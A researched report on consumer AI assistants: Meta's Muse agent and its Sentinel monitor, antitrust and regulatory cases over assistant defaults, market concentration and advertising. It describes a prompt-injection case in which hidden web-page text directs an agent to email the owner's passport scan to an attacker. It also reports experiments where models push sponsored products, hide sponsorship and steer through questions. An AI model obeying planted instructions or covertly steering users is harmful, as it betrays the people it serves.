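Meta's design for Muse deals with this by putting the rules outside the agent. A separate program, Sentinel, runs on the same virtual machine, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet without its approval. If Muse proposes deleting an email, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the owner. If Muse forgets an instruction, Sentinel's rules stay the same. Muse also keeps a record of everything it has done, which the owner can read.

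An attacker can cause the same kind of damage on purpose. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes how someone can place instructions for an AI on a web page that the AI will read. For example, a hotel listing might contain hidden text telling any agent that reads it to find its owner's passport scan and email it to the attacker. The model receives its owner's request and the page's text together, and may treat the hidden instructions as part of the request.

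The programmer Simon Willison has pointed out that theft of this kind requires access to private data, exposure to text written by strangers, and a way to send data out. A personal agent needs all three to rebook a trip. Sentinel addresses the third by checking what leaves the machine, but an attack could still get through by using a permission the owner has already granted.

Meta executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action start approving without reading. Muse therefore asks about sensitive actions and lets through lower-risk ones that the owner has already authorised. OpenAI's dots can't buy anything without approval.

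#### Who else can look

Users also have to trust the company that runs their agent, and Muse may need access to their email, calendar, finances and health data. According to SiliconANGLE, Meta vice president David Singleton told Wired that the company's policies forbid it to look inside users' virtual machines but that it technically could. Meta can also train its models on what people ask Muse, unless they opt out.

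Siegler thinks Muse's chances depend on whether Meta can overcome people's fears about privacy. A jury had already decided that Meta misled Facebook's users about privacy, and the resulting $25 billion penalty, payable to New Mexico, came on the same day that Zuckerberg announced the 10 million accounts.

Meta said it would release a version called Muse Confidential VM before the end of 2026. It would encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key that only the user holds, so Meta couldn't read its contents. Until it is released, anyone who connects a bank account to Muse is relying on Meta to follow its own policy.

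## Who may set the default: courts and regulators, 2024 to 2026

AI assistants depend on the companies whose platforms they run on. Google decides what opens when someone says "Hey Google" to an Android phone, Apple decides what the iPhone's side button does, and Meta decides which chatbots can operate on WhatsApp. All three also make their own assistants, and since 2024 courts and regulators in several countries have begun to limit how far the companies may favour them. American judges have mainly restricted the contracts that make a product the default, while European and Japanese regulators have also tried to open the phone itself to rivals.

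### The US search case reaches Gemini

In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, found that Google had broken Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against monopolies. Section 2 allows a company to have a monopoly but not to keep it by shutting out rivals. According to the California Lawyers Association, Google shut out rivals through contracts with browser developers, mobile carriers and phone makers that made it the default search engine, closing off the main ways of reaching people who search. Mehta found that the contracts covered about half of all US searches.

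The Justice Department had sued Google in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. When Mehta heard arguments about remedies in the spring of 2025, both sides discussed AI. A Google executive testified that the company had begun paying Samsung that January to preinstall Gemini, under a contract of at least two years. The Justice Department feared that Google would win the market for assistants the way it had kept the market for search. Google replied that it already faced new competition from AI. Eddy Cue, who runs Apple's services business, testified that searches in Safari had fallen that April for the first time, which he attributed to AI.

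Mehta accepted part of each argument in September 2025. He treated generative AI as a new threat to Google's dominance, according to DLA Piper's *Federal court orders remedies in Google antitrust case* (2025), and extended the remedies to the Gemini app so that Google couldn't use its old methods against that threat. But he thought a court should be careful in such a fast-changing market. He refused to make Google sell Chrome and wrote that predicting the future was "not exactly a judge's forte" (PBS, *Judge orders search shakeup in Google monopoly case*).

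The two sides then disagreed about what the ruling meant. Mehta settled the details on December 5, 2025, in a second *Memorandum Opinion* and a six-year final judgment. The table lists the terms that apply to Gemini, based on summaries from the Department of Justice, the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* and MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies*.

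| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Exclusive deals | Google can't stop a partner from also offering other companies' AI products |
| Bundling | Google can't make a licence for its other apps, or payment for placing them, depend on placing Gemini |
| Payment | Google can pay a partner to make Gemini the default |
| Length | A default deal can last no more than a year |
| Data | Google must share some search data with approved rivals, but no advertising data |

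Google can pay Samsung to make Gemini the default assistant on next year's phones, but it can't require Samsung to leave out a rival such as Perplexity, or threaten to withhold the Play Store if Samsung refuses. The one-year limit on default contracts is meant to give AI companies a regular chance to bid, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025).

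An annual auction for default placement helps rivals only if one of them can afford to win it. Google won the search defaults because it earned more from each search than anyone else could, and would have won them every year on the same terms. The outcome for assistants is harder to predict, because Google earns little from Gemini so far and ChatGPT already has many paying users. But OpenAI is losing money, while Google can pay out of its search profits. Judge Mehta allowed the payments to continue partly because a ban could have hurt the partners that receive them, such as Apple.

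The data rule covers only companies that meet security standards, accept audits and show that they plan to compete in general search or search advertising. OpenAI might qualify because ChatGPT answers questions from the web, but a startup whose agent only manages email would not. The data may not help much, since Allcott and colleagues estimated that having all of Google's search and click data would improve Bing's results only slightly.

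Samsung's Galaxy S26, released in early 2026, came with both Gemini and Perplexity, which had its own wake phrase. This is one weak sign that the remedies ruling affected phones. Motorola had already preinstalled Perplexity in April 2025, before the ruling, so Samsung might have done the same anyway.

#### The appeals

Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to throw out the 2024 finding. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," it argues in a filing quoted by MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The Justice Department and the states want the court to uphold the finding and stop Google from sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and other partners. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states' argument that Google will otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults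 with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct."

The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the D.C. Circuit to hear the search appeal as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. A decision is therefore unlikely before 2027, more than six years after the lawsuit began. In the lower court, the two sides are still arguing over how to carry out the remedies, and Google says the enforcers' proposals go beyond what Judge Mehta ordered (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

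### Android and the Digital Markets Act

The EU designed the Digital Markets Act to avoid such long cases. It puts duties on "gatekeepers", the very large platforms that the European Commission has designated. The Commission doesn't have to prove that a company harmed competition in each case. Under Article 6(7), if Google's own services can use a feature of Android, rival services must be able to use it too, free of charge. Google may restrict access only where strictly necessary to protect the integrity of the system.

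About 60% of mobile users in the EU have Android phones. On July 16, 2026, the European Commission told Google how to open 11 Android features to other companies' assistants. Its *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists the features in four groups, which the table simplifies.

| What the assistant has to do | Features that Google must share | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Open when the user wants it | Pressing the home button; a wake word | No |
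| Understand the situation | Live microphone, camera and screen input; data that apps store on the phone; suggestions based on context | For the last two |
| Carry out a task | Actions inside apps; operating apps on screen; changing phone settings | Yes, for all three |
| Run quickly | Google's on-device AI models; the rival's own models; working in the background | No |

Under these rules, someone with an Android phone who prefers Claude could call it by voice with the screen off and have it write an email and send it through Gmail. Gemini might still be the phone's default assistant, because phone makers stay free to choose the default and to charge for it. The Commission also bars Google from reserving these features for the default assistant. A company could still pay to make its assistant the first one people meet, but that assistant would no longer get better access to the phone than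 its rivals.

Small developers as well as large AI companies wanted this. The Open Home Foundation's *A big win for Android interoperability* describes its complaint to the Commission that Google had reserved wake-word detection for Gemini. The foundation supports Home Assistant, a free program for controlling lights, heating and other devices at home.

#### Who certifies the rivals

Google may limit five of the features to assistants that meet privacy and security standards. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) points out that these are the features a rival needs most, because without them an assistant can't see what the user is doing or act on it. An agent that rebooks a cancelled flight by opening the airline's app would need at least one of them.

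The Commission says that independent bodies will certify assistants alongside Google, and that each application must take no more than four weeks. *Keeping the Gate* notes that Google approves those bodies, and can temporarily suspend a certified assistant on consistent evidence of serious harm to users. Google will therefore help decide whether its own competitors are safe, whereas the Commission refused to let Apple decide who could benefit when it told Apple how to open iPhone features to other companies' devices. The Commission may have relaxed its view because an agent that can operate someone's banking app is more dangerous than a pair of headphones.

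None of this has affected users yet. Google has until August 1, 2027 to make most of the changes, seven months later than the Commission first proposed, and until August 2028 to let several wake words work at once. The Commission can't fine Google under this procedure, but it could open a separate investigation if Google doesn't comply.

A second decision requires Google to start sharing search data in January 2027, and AI chatbots that search the web are eligible to receive it, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

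### Why European iPhones don't have Siri AI

Apple faces the same duty on the iPhone and iPad. In June 2026 it announced that it would not release Siri AI on either device in the EU, although Europeans could use it on Macs and Vision Pro headsets. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blames regulators for rejecting every solution it proposed. One was the Trusted System Agent, intermediary software that would control what other companies' assistants could access on the iPhone. Apple says that without a safeguard like this, it would have to give any assistant wide access to people's data and control over their apps.

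The Commission replied that the decision was Apple's alone. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). Il Sole 24 Ore reports that he also said Apple had wanted an exemption of at least 18 months, which the Commission refused. Tim Cook spoke to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, on June 30, but Siri AI stayed blocked. In August the Commission published its own account, which Lefebvre (2026), in *Siri AI en Europe*, found quite different from Apple's.

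Both versions can be accurate. The law doesn't forbid Siri AI, but once Apple releases it on the iPhone, rivals are entitled to the features it uses. That duty doesn't cover the Mac, where Apple is releasing Siri AI, so the law clearly explains the difference. An 18-month exemption would also have given Apple a long head start. Claude gained most of its American app users within a few months, and assistants that could act inside people's apps might grow at least as fast.

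The dispute is hurting Europeans with iPhones, who for now get neither the new Siri nor rival assistants with equal access. The Commission would have to show that the eventual competition is worth the wait, and it can't yet.

### Meta's terms for WhatsApp

The WhatsApp case is the clearest example of a platform shutting rivals out. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of the service businesses use to reach customers on WhatsApp, banning companies whose main product was a general-purpose AI assistant. A shop could still use a chatbot to answer questions about its orders. Existing general-purpose assistants had to leave by January 15, 2026, which would have left Meta AI as the only one on WhatsApp.

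OpenAI said that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT through WhatsApp. That was few compared with the 800 million who used ChatGPT each week, and most of the WhatsApp users could install the ChatGPT app instead. Startups had more to lose. Poke, an assistant from the Interaction Company, works through messaging apps, so losing WhatsApp would cut it off from most Europeans.

#### Italy and the Commission

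Italy's competition authority acted first. It had been investigating since July 2025 whether Meta abused its dominant position by building Meta AI into WhatsApp, and in December it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy during the investigation. European law allows such temporary orders when a company appears to be breaking the rules and waiting could cause serious, irreparable harm.

Meta let chatbots keep serving Italian phone numbers, but said it would charge their operators for each reply, about 7 US cents according to TechCrunch. In March 2026 Meta offered paid access in the rest of the EU.

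At 7 cents a reply, someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day on WhatsApp would cost its maker $21 a month in fees. If one user in twelve pays $20 a month, as with ChatGPT, the maker earns an average of $1.67 a month per user, enough for 24 replies. Meta AI doesn't have to pay the fee. These figures support the view of Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, that the fee was "not economically sustainable for competitors".

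On June 9, 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp within five working days. This was the Commission's first order of its kind since 2019, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). The order can last until June 2029 or until the investigation ends, and Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it doesn't comply (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

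Meta said it would appeal and complained that some of the world's largest companies would get for free a product that ordinary European businesses pay for. That objection is reasonable in OpenAI's case, but it doesn't explain why Meta first banned the chatbots outright instead of charging them. Meta also argued that chatbots put technical pressure on WhatsApp and that rivals didn't need the app to reach people. The Commission rejected both points, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The Commission has not yet ruled on whether Meta broke the law.

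ChatGPT has since returned to WhatsApp, according to the technology site Notebookcheck. Its return is the only visible effect the European measures have had on users so far, and neither OpenAI nor Meta appears to have published how many people use it there.

### Japan and the UK

Japan's smartphone law, which applies to Apple and Google, took full effect on December 18, 2025. Like the European act, it requires them to give other companies' apps the same access to phone features that their own apps have. A company that breaks this rule can owe a penalty of 20% of the related sales. Apple responded by letting iPhone owners in Japan set the side button to open another company's voice assistant.

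The Japanese law allows Apple to refuse access for reasons of security, privacy or child protection if nothing less restrictive would work, whereas the European Commission accepts only threats to the integrity of the system. This may be why Apple agreed to open the button in Japan while holding Siri AI back from European iPhones.

The Japanese change is also much smaller than what the EU wants. The button opens the chosen app, but the app doesn't gain Siri's ability to search the owner's messages and email. Japan has addressed the first row of the Android table but mostly not the second or third. Neither Apple nor the regulator appears to have published how many people have changed the button. The number is probably small, since owners have to find the setting themselves, and even mandatory choice screens led few people to switch.

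The UK can make similar rules but has been slower to do so for assistants. Under a 2024 law, its Competition and Markets Authority can designate companies with substantial and entrenched market power and set rules for their conduct. In October 2025 it designated Google in search, and both Apple and Google in mobile platforms. The search designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant, which the authority said it would keep under review.

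Its first proposals, in early 2026, included choice screens for search engines. Apple and Google also offered commitments about their app stores. Apple agreed to set up a way for developers to request access to iPhone features, so a British developer can ask to use the side button, but Apple doesn't have to agree.

### xAI against Apple and OpenAI

xAI, the company behind Grok, sued Apple and OpenAI in a Texas federal court in August 2025. It alleged that their agreement to put ChatGPT in Siri was exclusive and shut other chatbots out of the iPhone, and that Apple had also ranked rivals unfairly in the App Store. It asked for billions of dollars in damages. Apple and OpenAI denied the claims, and that autumn the judge refused to dismiss the case, which meant only that xAI could try to prove it.

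To win its claim over the exclusive deal, xAI has to show that the deal closed off a substantial part of the market. In the Google case, the contracts covered about half of all searches. xAI would need to know how many chatbot questions go through Siri, and Apple hasn't published a figure. The number may well be low, because iPhone owners can open any chatbot's app themselves.

Market shares since the lawsuit don't help xAI's case either. ChatGPT's share of assistant use fell and Claude's rose while ChatGPT was still the only outside assistant in Siri. Claude could hardly have grown so fast if access through Siri had been decisive. The Siri deal may still have hurt xAI, since ChatGPT might have lost more ground without it.

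### Are early rules worth it?

The economist Fiona Scott Morton argues for acting early in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (Scott Morton, 2026), written for the Brussels think tank Bruegel. Most people carry one phone, so they won't use an assistant that works badly on it. If Google keeps the best features for Gemini, more people will use Gemini, and Google can learn from their use to improve it further. The market could then tip, leaving one firm too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Google's monopoly in search had formed long before the courts dealt with it, and she argues that preventing a monopoly is cheaper than trying to undo one.

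The history of the search case supports the last step, but her account of how the market would tip fits the evidence less well. Google has not yet turned its control of Android into a chatbot monopoly. Gemini has had better access to Android than any rival for years, yet ChatGPT still leads, and Gemini's share of daily app users in the United States fell during 2026.

Agents could be different from chatbots. People can type a question into any app, but an agent has to read messages, operate other apps and work in the background, and on Android only Google's services can do all three. Scott Morton's argument is therefore stronger for agents than for chatbots, the stage of the contest that ChatGPT won. She also wants regulators to investigate the partnership between Apple and Google, since Gemini now powers the assistants on both iPhones and Android phones.

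#### ChatGPT as a reason to wait

Opponents of early rules point to how quickly AI upset the search market. *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition*, from the Reason Foundation, an American think tank that favours free markets, cites the timing of the Google case as evidence of the limits of antitrust law. In its account, the government spent years trying to open up search, and then a product no court had planned for did more to challenge Google.

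This is a strong argument against breaking companies up, and Mehta's caution reflects it. ChatGPT grew without being a default, which shows that a sufficiently new and useful product can overcome a rival's default. The argument is weaker against rules on access, because ChatGPT's growth depended on Apple and Google letting anyone install it. Meta's ban on rival chatbots on WhatsApp shows that a platform owner may close a channel once a rival uses it successfully, and startups less famous than ChatGPT would find it harder to get people to look for them elsewhere.

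#### Privacy and security

Google has warned that giving outside apps such deep access to Android risks a security catastrophe (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). Apple makes a similar argument about Siri. The risk is real because hidden instructions can make an agent act against its owner, and each additional assistant with that access gives attackers another program to target. The Commission relies partly on users' consent, which protects people less when they are asked for it too often.

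The same dangers apply to Gemini and Siri AI, however, which justifies testing every assistant that wants this access rather than trusting only the phone's maker. The Commission's certification scheme comes close to that for outside companies, although an independent body would be a better judge than Google, which has its own assistant. Apple's objection is also weaker for some features. Opening a rival's app with the side button exposes little data, and Apple already allows it in Japan, so security can't be the main reason iPhone owners elsewhere don't have the choice.

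## What a concentrated market would mean for users

The argument for acting early assumes that people would be worse off if one or two firms supplied nearly everyone's assistant. Whether that is true depends on how concentrated the market already is and what a firm with most of the market could do to its users.

### How concentrated the market is

Competition authorities measure concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market, with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of every firm's percentage share. A market with a single firm scores 100², or 10,000, and one with ten equal firms scores 1,000.

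Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) gives Sensor Tower's worldwide shares for the end of May 2026 as 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude. These three alone produce

46.4² + 27.7² + 10.3² = 2,153 + 767 + 106 = 3,026

The other assistants share the remaining 15.6%. If none of them has more than 5%, they add at most about 75 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Under US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and this one is well above that threshold. A market split equally among three firms would score 3,333.

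How concentrated the market looks depends heavily on how market share is defined. Sensor Tower's figures probably count some people more than once, which makes the market look less concentrated than it is if most people rely on one assistant. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) asked 1,999 American users which assistants they had used in the past month and which one they used for each kind of task. For the same people, counting every assistant they had used gives a very different concentration score from counting only their main assistant, the one that gets most of their tasks.

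| Basis for the shares | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly audiences worldwide, May 2026 | 46.4 | 27.7 | 10.3 | 3,026 to 3,100 |
| Assistants used in the past month, US, June 2026, scaled to add up to 100 | 29.3 | 26.5 | 11.7 | 1,960 |
| Main assistant, US, June 2026 | 58.2 | 25.4 | 7.0 | 4,100 |
| Visits to seven assistant websites worldwide, October 2026 | 56.6 | 24.7 | 11.7 | 3,950 to 3,990 |

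Both scores are above 1,800. The score of 4,100 is the best guide to whose advice people get, and the score of 1,960 is a better guide to how many people have a second assistant available.

The result is similar for time spent. Huang reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in assistant apps in early 2026. If the three had split 90% equally, the index would have been 2,700, and any unequal split would have made it higher.

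None of the usage logs include Meta AI inside WhatsApp or Google's AI Mode. Counting them would probably raise Google's and Meta's shares and lower OpenAI's, but the index could rise or fall. Shares are also changing quickly. In December 2024 ChatGPT's 65.3% share alone contributed 4,264 points, so Sensor Tower's version of the index fell by more than 1,100 points over the next 17 months. Regulators use the index mainly to decide which mergers to examine more closely, and a high score doesn't show that a firm is mistreating its customers.

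The evidence for particular harms varies a great deal.

| Possible effect on users | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Advertisements beside answers | Observed in ChatGPT since February 2026 |
| Conversations used to choose advertisements | Observed at Meta since December 2025, and in ChatGPT |
| Advice tilted toward sponsors | Observed in experiments, but not in a major public assistant |
| Stored memory that discourages switching | Reported by individual users, but nobody has measured its size |
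| Higher prices or a poorer free service | Inferred from search and social media |
| One error repeated to millions of people | Conjecture |
| Wide disruption when one service fails | Conjecture |

### Prices and free access

Prices have not risen for users so far. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month, the same as when OpenAI introduced it in February 2023, and its models are far better now.

A firm that gives its product away can still make it worse, by showing more advertisements, allowing fewer messages or switching free users to a weaker model. Search is the main precedent. Judge Mehta's 2024 ruling describes an internal study in which Google found that it could make its results significantly worse without losing search revenue. Mehta also found that Google had charged advertisers more for text ads than it could have in a competitive market. Advertisers probably pass some of that cost on to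 their customers.

Evans suggests that AI models could develop like airliners and advanced chips, where each generation costs more to develop until only a few firms can afford it. He doesn't predict what those firms would charge. They might earn high margins, or sell access at close to cost because some of them make their money from other products.

Open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, which anyone can download and run, limit what those firms could charge for an ordinary chatbot. If OpenAI doubled its price, a rival could offer a similar service on a free model and pay only for the computers. The limit would be weaker for personal agents, because a cheap model doesn't help a startup that Meta keeps off WhatsApp or whose agent can't operate the other apps on a phone.

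### Advertising in ChatGPT

On February 9, 2026, OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT to logged-in American adults on its free plan and its low-cost Go plan (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). By the end of August, it was selling ads in more than 40 countries at a rate of $1 billion a year (OpenAI, *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026).

The company says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it labels ads as sponsored and keeps them visually separate, and that advertisers never see anyone's conversations. It chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their reactions to earlier ads, so someone asking about recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. During the test, it did not show ads to people it believed to be under 18, or next to subjects such as health and politics. Users who dislike ads can pay for Plus, or turn the ads off on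 the free plan and accept fewer messages a day.

If OpenAI earns a billion dollars a year from ads shown to about a billion weekly users, it makes roughly $1 per user. Meta earns about 18 cents a day from each daily user, or about $65 a year. The comparison is rough, because daily users are more active than weekly ones and OpenAI's ads were less than seven months old. Still, it suggests that OpenAI could earn far more by showing more ads. Huang reports that the number of ads people saw in ChatGPT rose more than sevenfold between March and May.

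Ad formats are also changing. In September OpenAI started testing Sponsored Agents, which let someone who clicks an ad continue the conversation with a business's own agent (*Reimagining advertising with AI*). In October it introduced larger ads with pictures (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). A Sponsored Agent doesn't break the promise about ChatGPT's answers, because the user is no longer reading ChatGPT's answer. But the user may forget that after several friendly replies in the same app.

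#### Whether ads change the answers

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have published a test of whether ads affect what ChatGPT recommends. In March 2026 the company reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" but did not publish the metrics. Trust metrics would be a weak test of whether ads affect recommendations, because an assistant can steer people who remain happy with it, as the experiments below show.

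Answers could also become more commercial without a company deciding to sell them or an advertiser influencing them. OpenAI says that most ad campaigns are now billed by the click or aim for an outcome such as a sale, so it earns more when an answer makes someone more likely to click an ad. Suppose it tested two versions of ChatGPT on random groups of users, and the second brought in 3% more ad revenue because it mentioned products slightly more often. If managers kept the higher-earning version in twenty such tests, the small changes would add up. This is conjecture about OpenAI. Its stated rule is that it optimises answers for helpfulness, but that protects users only if the teams choosing between versions ignore ad revenue.

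*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that telling a model to work advertisements into its replies lowered its scores on some benchmarks by only about 2%. Such a small drop would not drive many users away, so competition on quality alone might not stop a firm from putting ads in its answers.

#### What people say about ads

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) surveyed 48 people in April 2025. Of these, 64.6% called ads in an assistant's answers unacceptable and 4.2% called them acceptable. Over a third mentioned trust or objectivity as a concern.

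Zou's survey measured this dislike in dollars. Each person made six choices between two imaginary subscription plans, which differed at random in price and in whether they included sponsored answers, human review of conversations, or training on conversations. From these choices, Zou estimated that it would take a price cut of $6.46 a month to make up for sponsored content, $11.20 for human review and $2.97 for training. The choices were hypothetical, and people usually give up imaginary money more easily than real money. Zou also works at Profound, a company that helps brands track how they appear in AI answers. But $6.46 a month is so far above the roughly 8 cents that OpenAI earns from the average user's ads that some of the gap is probably real.

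A separate, clearly labelled ad is presumably less objectionable than a sponsored answer. But *LLMAdBench* (2026) points out that putting an ad at the top of a reply makes it easy to notice but delays the answer the person came for.

### Advice that earns a commission

A firm whose assistant recommends products may also earn a commission on some of them. Researchers have run several experiments on what would happen if the assistant favored those products.

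The largest is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026). They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks to choose one of 5,495 Kindle titles, and participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. If participants had chosen at random, about 20% would have picked a sponsored book.

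| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

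The last column shows what proportion of the books a participant named as promoted really were promoted, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of participants who used the persuasive chatbot reported any bias. The labels reduced the chatbot's success by 5.7 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference unless the model was instructed to persuade. The models seem to have persuaded readers mainly by talking down the alternatives. They added warnings about books that weren't sponsored, or described them in a flat sentence or two, while sponsored books got about 67 more words each. Conversations with more of these tactics were more likely to end in a sponsored choice. But the study did not control which tactics a model used, so a reader who was easy to persuade may have drawn out more of them.

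Participants who had been talked into a book were as willing as anyone else to keep it when offered $1 instead. After learning what had happened, about 5% of them switched to the dollar, compared with about 1% of those who had used the search page. The steering therefore didn't leave people feeling cheated at the time, so surveys of user satisfaction would miss it.

Books are cheap and a matter of taste, and participants were choosing a gift. Someone spending $900 on a laptop would probably check elsewhere. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, whereas a real advertiser would pay to reach people already likely to want the product.

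The neutral-description row is closest to what OpenAI says it does, although ChatGPT's ads are labeled and kept separate from its answers. On this evidence, its current ads should shift choices only a little. Any firm could produce the larger effects in the table by changing an instruction that users can't see.

#### Models that favour the sponsor on a hint

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would put a sponsor ahead of a customer when nudged, but not firmly ordered, to do so. In the test, 23 models recommended flights for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. Each model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of customer, and picked the sponsoring airlines at random to cancel out any brand preference.

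Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in about 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Models recommended it 64% of the time when a customer's messages suggested a well-paid job and 49% of the time when they suggested the customer was poorer. In another test, GPT-5.1 left out in 89% of cases that a recommendation was sponsored, and Claude 4.5 Opus left this out in 98%.

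These models date from 2025, and no customers were involved. The range from 28% to 83% still matters for concentration, because a traveller who gets bad advice from one assistant may get better advice from another. If there were only one assistant, everyone's advice would depend on a single firm's choices about training and instructions.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight experiment on twelve models, with very similar results, and then tested a defence that ordinary users could try. A request of roughly twenty words for a table of the options cut sponsored recommendations 47-fold on average in ten open models and to zero in two from OpenAI, presumably because a table forces the model to set prices side by side. The defence takes little effort, but only people who suspect a problem will use it, and in the book experiment fewer than a quarter suspected one.

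#### Steering through questions

An assistant can also influence a choice through the questions it asks. Suppose one kettle boils fastest and another is cheaper and quieter. An assistant that asks only "How important is speed to you?" will recommend the first kettle to many people who would have preferred the second, without telling them anything false.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested whether an assistant can steer shoppers toward a sponsored product through the questions it asks. The sponsored product was the best choice in 16 of the 40 simulated shopping cases. The model making the final selection picked it 40% of the time when the assistant asked neutral questions, and 70% of the time when the assistant asked a question aimed at the product's strengths. The targeted question led to a worse choice in 12 cases and a better one in none. The shoppers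 were programs with preset preferences, so the size of the effect among people is unknown. An auditor would find this steering hard to detect, because each answer looks fair when read without the questions that came before it.

No published evidence shows a major assistant taking commissions and tilting its advice, but several firms have an incentive to do so. Meta is considering taking a share of purchases made through Muse, and Amazon's assistant recommends goods in Amazon's own shop. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) tracked what people did online after an assistant named a brand, and found that people who used both ChatGPT and Gemini responded about equally to each. This suggests that the assistant with the most users will have the most influence over what people buy.

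### Conversations as advertising data

Meta has used people's conversations with Meta AI to target ads since December 16, 2025, according to *Meta is using private AI chats for ads* (2025) by Proton, which sells privacy products and has an interest in alarming people. A Japanese government working group that checked Google, Meta, TikTok and the Japanese company LY in 2026 also found that Meta uses conversations that users aged 18 and over have with Meta AI for advertising, 日本時事新聞's *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用 総務省WG、大手4社の利用者情報の点検結果まとめる* (2026) reports.

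In June 2026 Meta announced that it would personalise Meta AI's replies using data on what people do on other companies' websites and apps, which it already collected for ads. People can turn off the personalisation, but Meta will still collect the data (Gangwar 2026, *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites*). Someone who looks at running shoes in an online shop could get a different answer when they ask Meta AI about sore knees.

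A conversation can include a person's income, their reasons for wanting something and what is stopping them from buying it, while a search query is usually a few words. OpenAI tells advertisers that people who come to ChatGPT explain "what matters to them, and the constraints they face". It doesn't share conversations with advertisers, but it lets them use custom audiences, which in online advertising usually means lists of people a business already knows. The information that helps an assistant give good advice also helps an ad system identify when someone is easiest to sell to.

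Concentration affects how easily users can leave. A WhatsApp user can ignore Meta AI but can't remove it, and can't easily leave WhatsApp if their family is on it. Many people also don't know whether they have a reason to leave. In Zou's survey, more than 80% were concerned about how firms use their conversations, yet roughly 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on those conversations, and only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. People who knew the policy used more protective settings, such as temporary chats, and knowledge was more strongly associated with using them than concern was. Older users were about as worried as younger ones but half as likely to know the policy.

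### Lock-in through memory

Switching costs let a firm charge more than an equally good rival. Suppose someone would need three hours to give a new assistant the information the old one has, and they value their time at $15 an hour. Switching would cost them $45, so their current firm could charge up to $3.75 a month more than the rival for a year before they would gain by leaving. If they could move everything in ten minutes, switching would cost $2.50, and the firm could charge only about 20 cents a month more. A firm with a free assistant can use the same advantage to show more ads.

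*One Is Not Enough* (2026), an interview study of people who use several assistants, describes one person who talks to Gemini about birdwatching and won't switch because "Claude would just think I'm a weirdo". He said he could retrain a new assistant, but it would be too annoying. Others moved freely between assistants, for instance by writing an essay in ChatGPT and pasting it into Claude for polishing. Memory seems to discourage switching more in personal conversations than in tasks where people can paste in everything the new assistant needs.

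ChatGPT users can already download their conversations, and EU data protection law entitles people to a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have given a company. Users can also ask an assistant to list what it remembers about them and paste the list into a rival. These methods transfer facts about a user better than an assistant's judgements about them. The EU right, for example, generally excludes what a firm has inferred, such as that someone loses interest in long answers. Copying a personal agent's chats also doesn't transfer its account connections, permissions and unfinished jobs.

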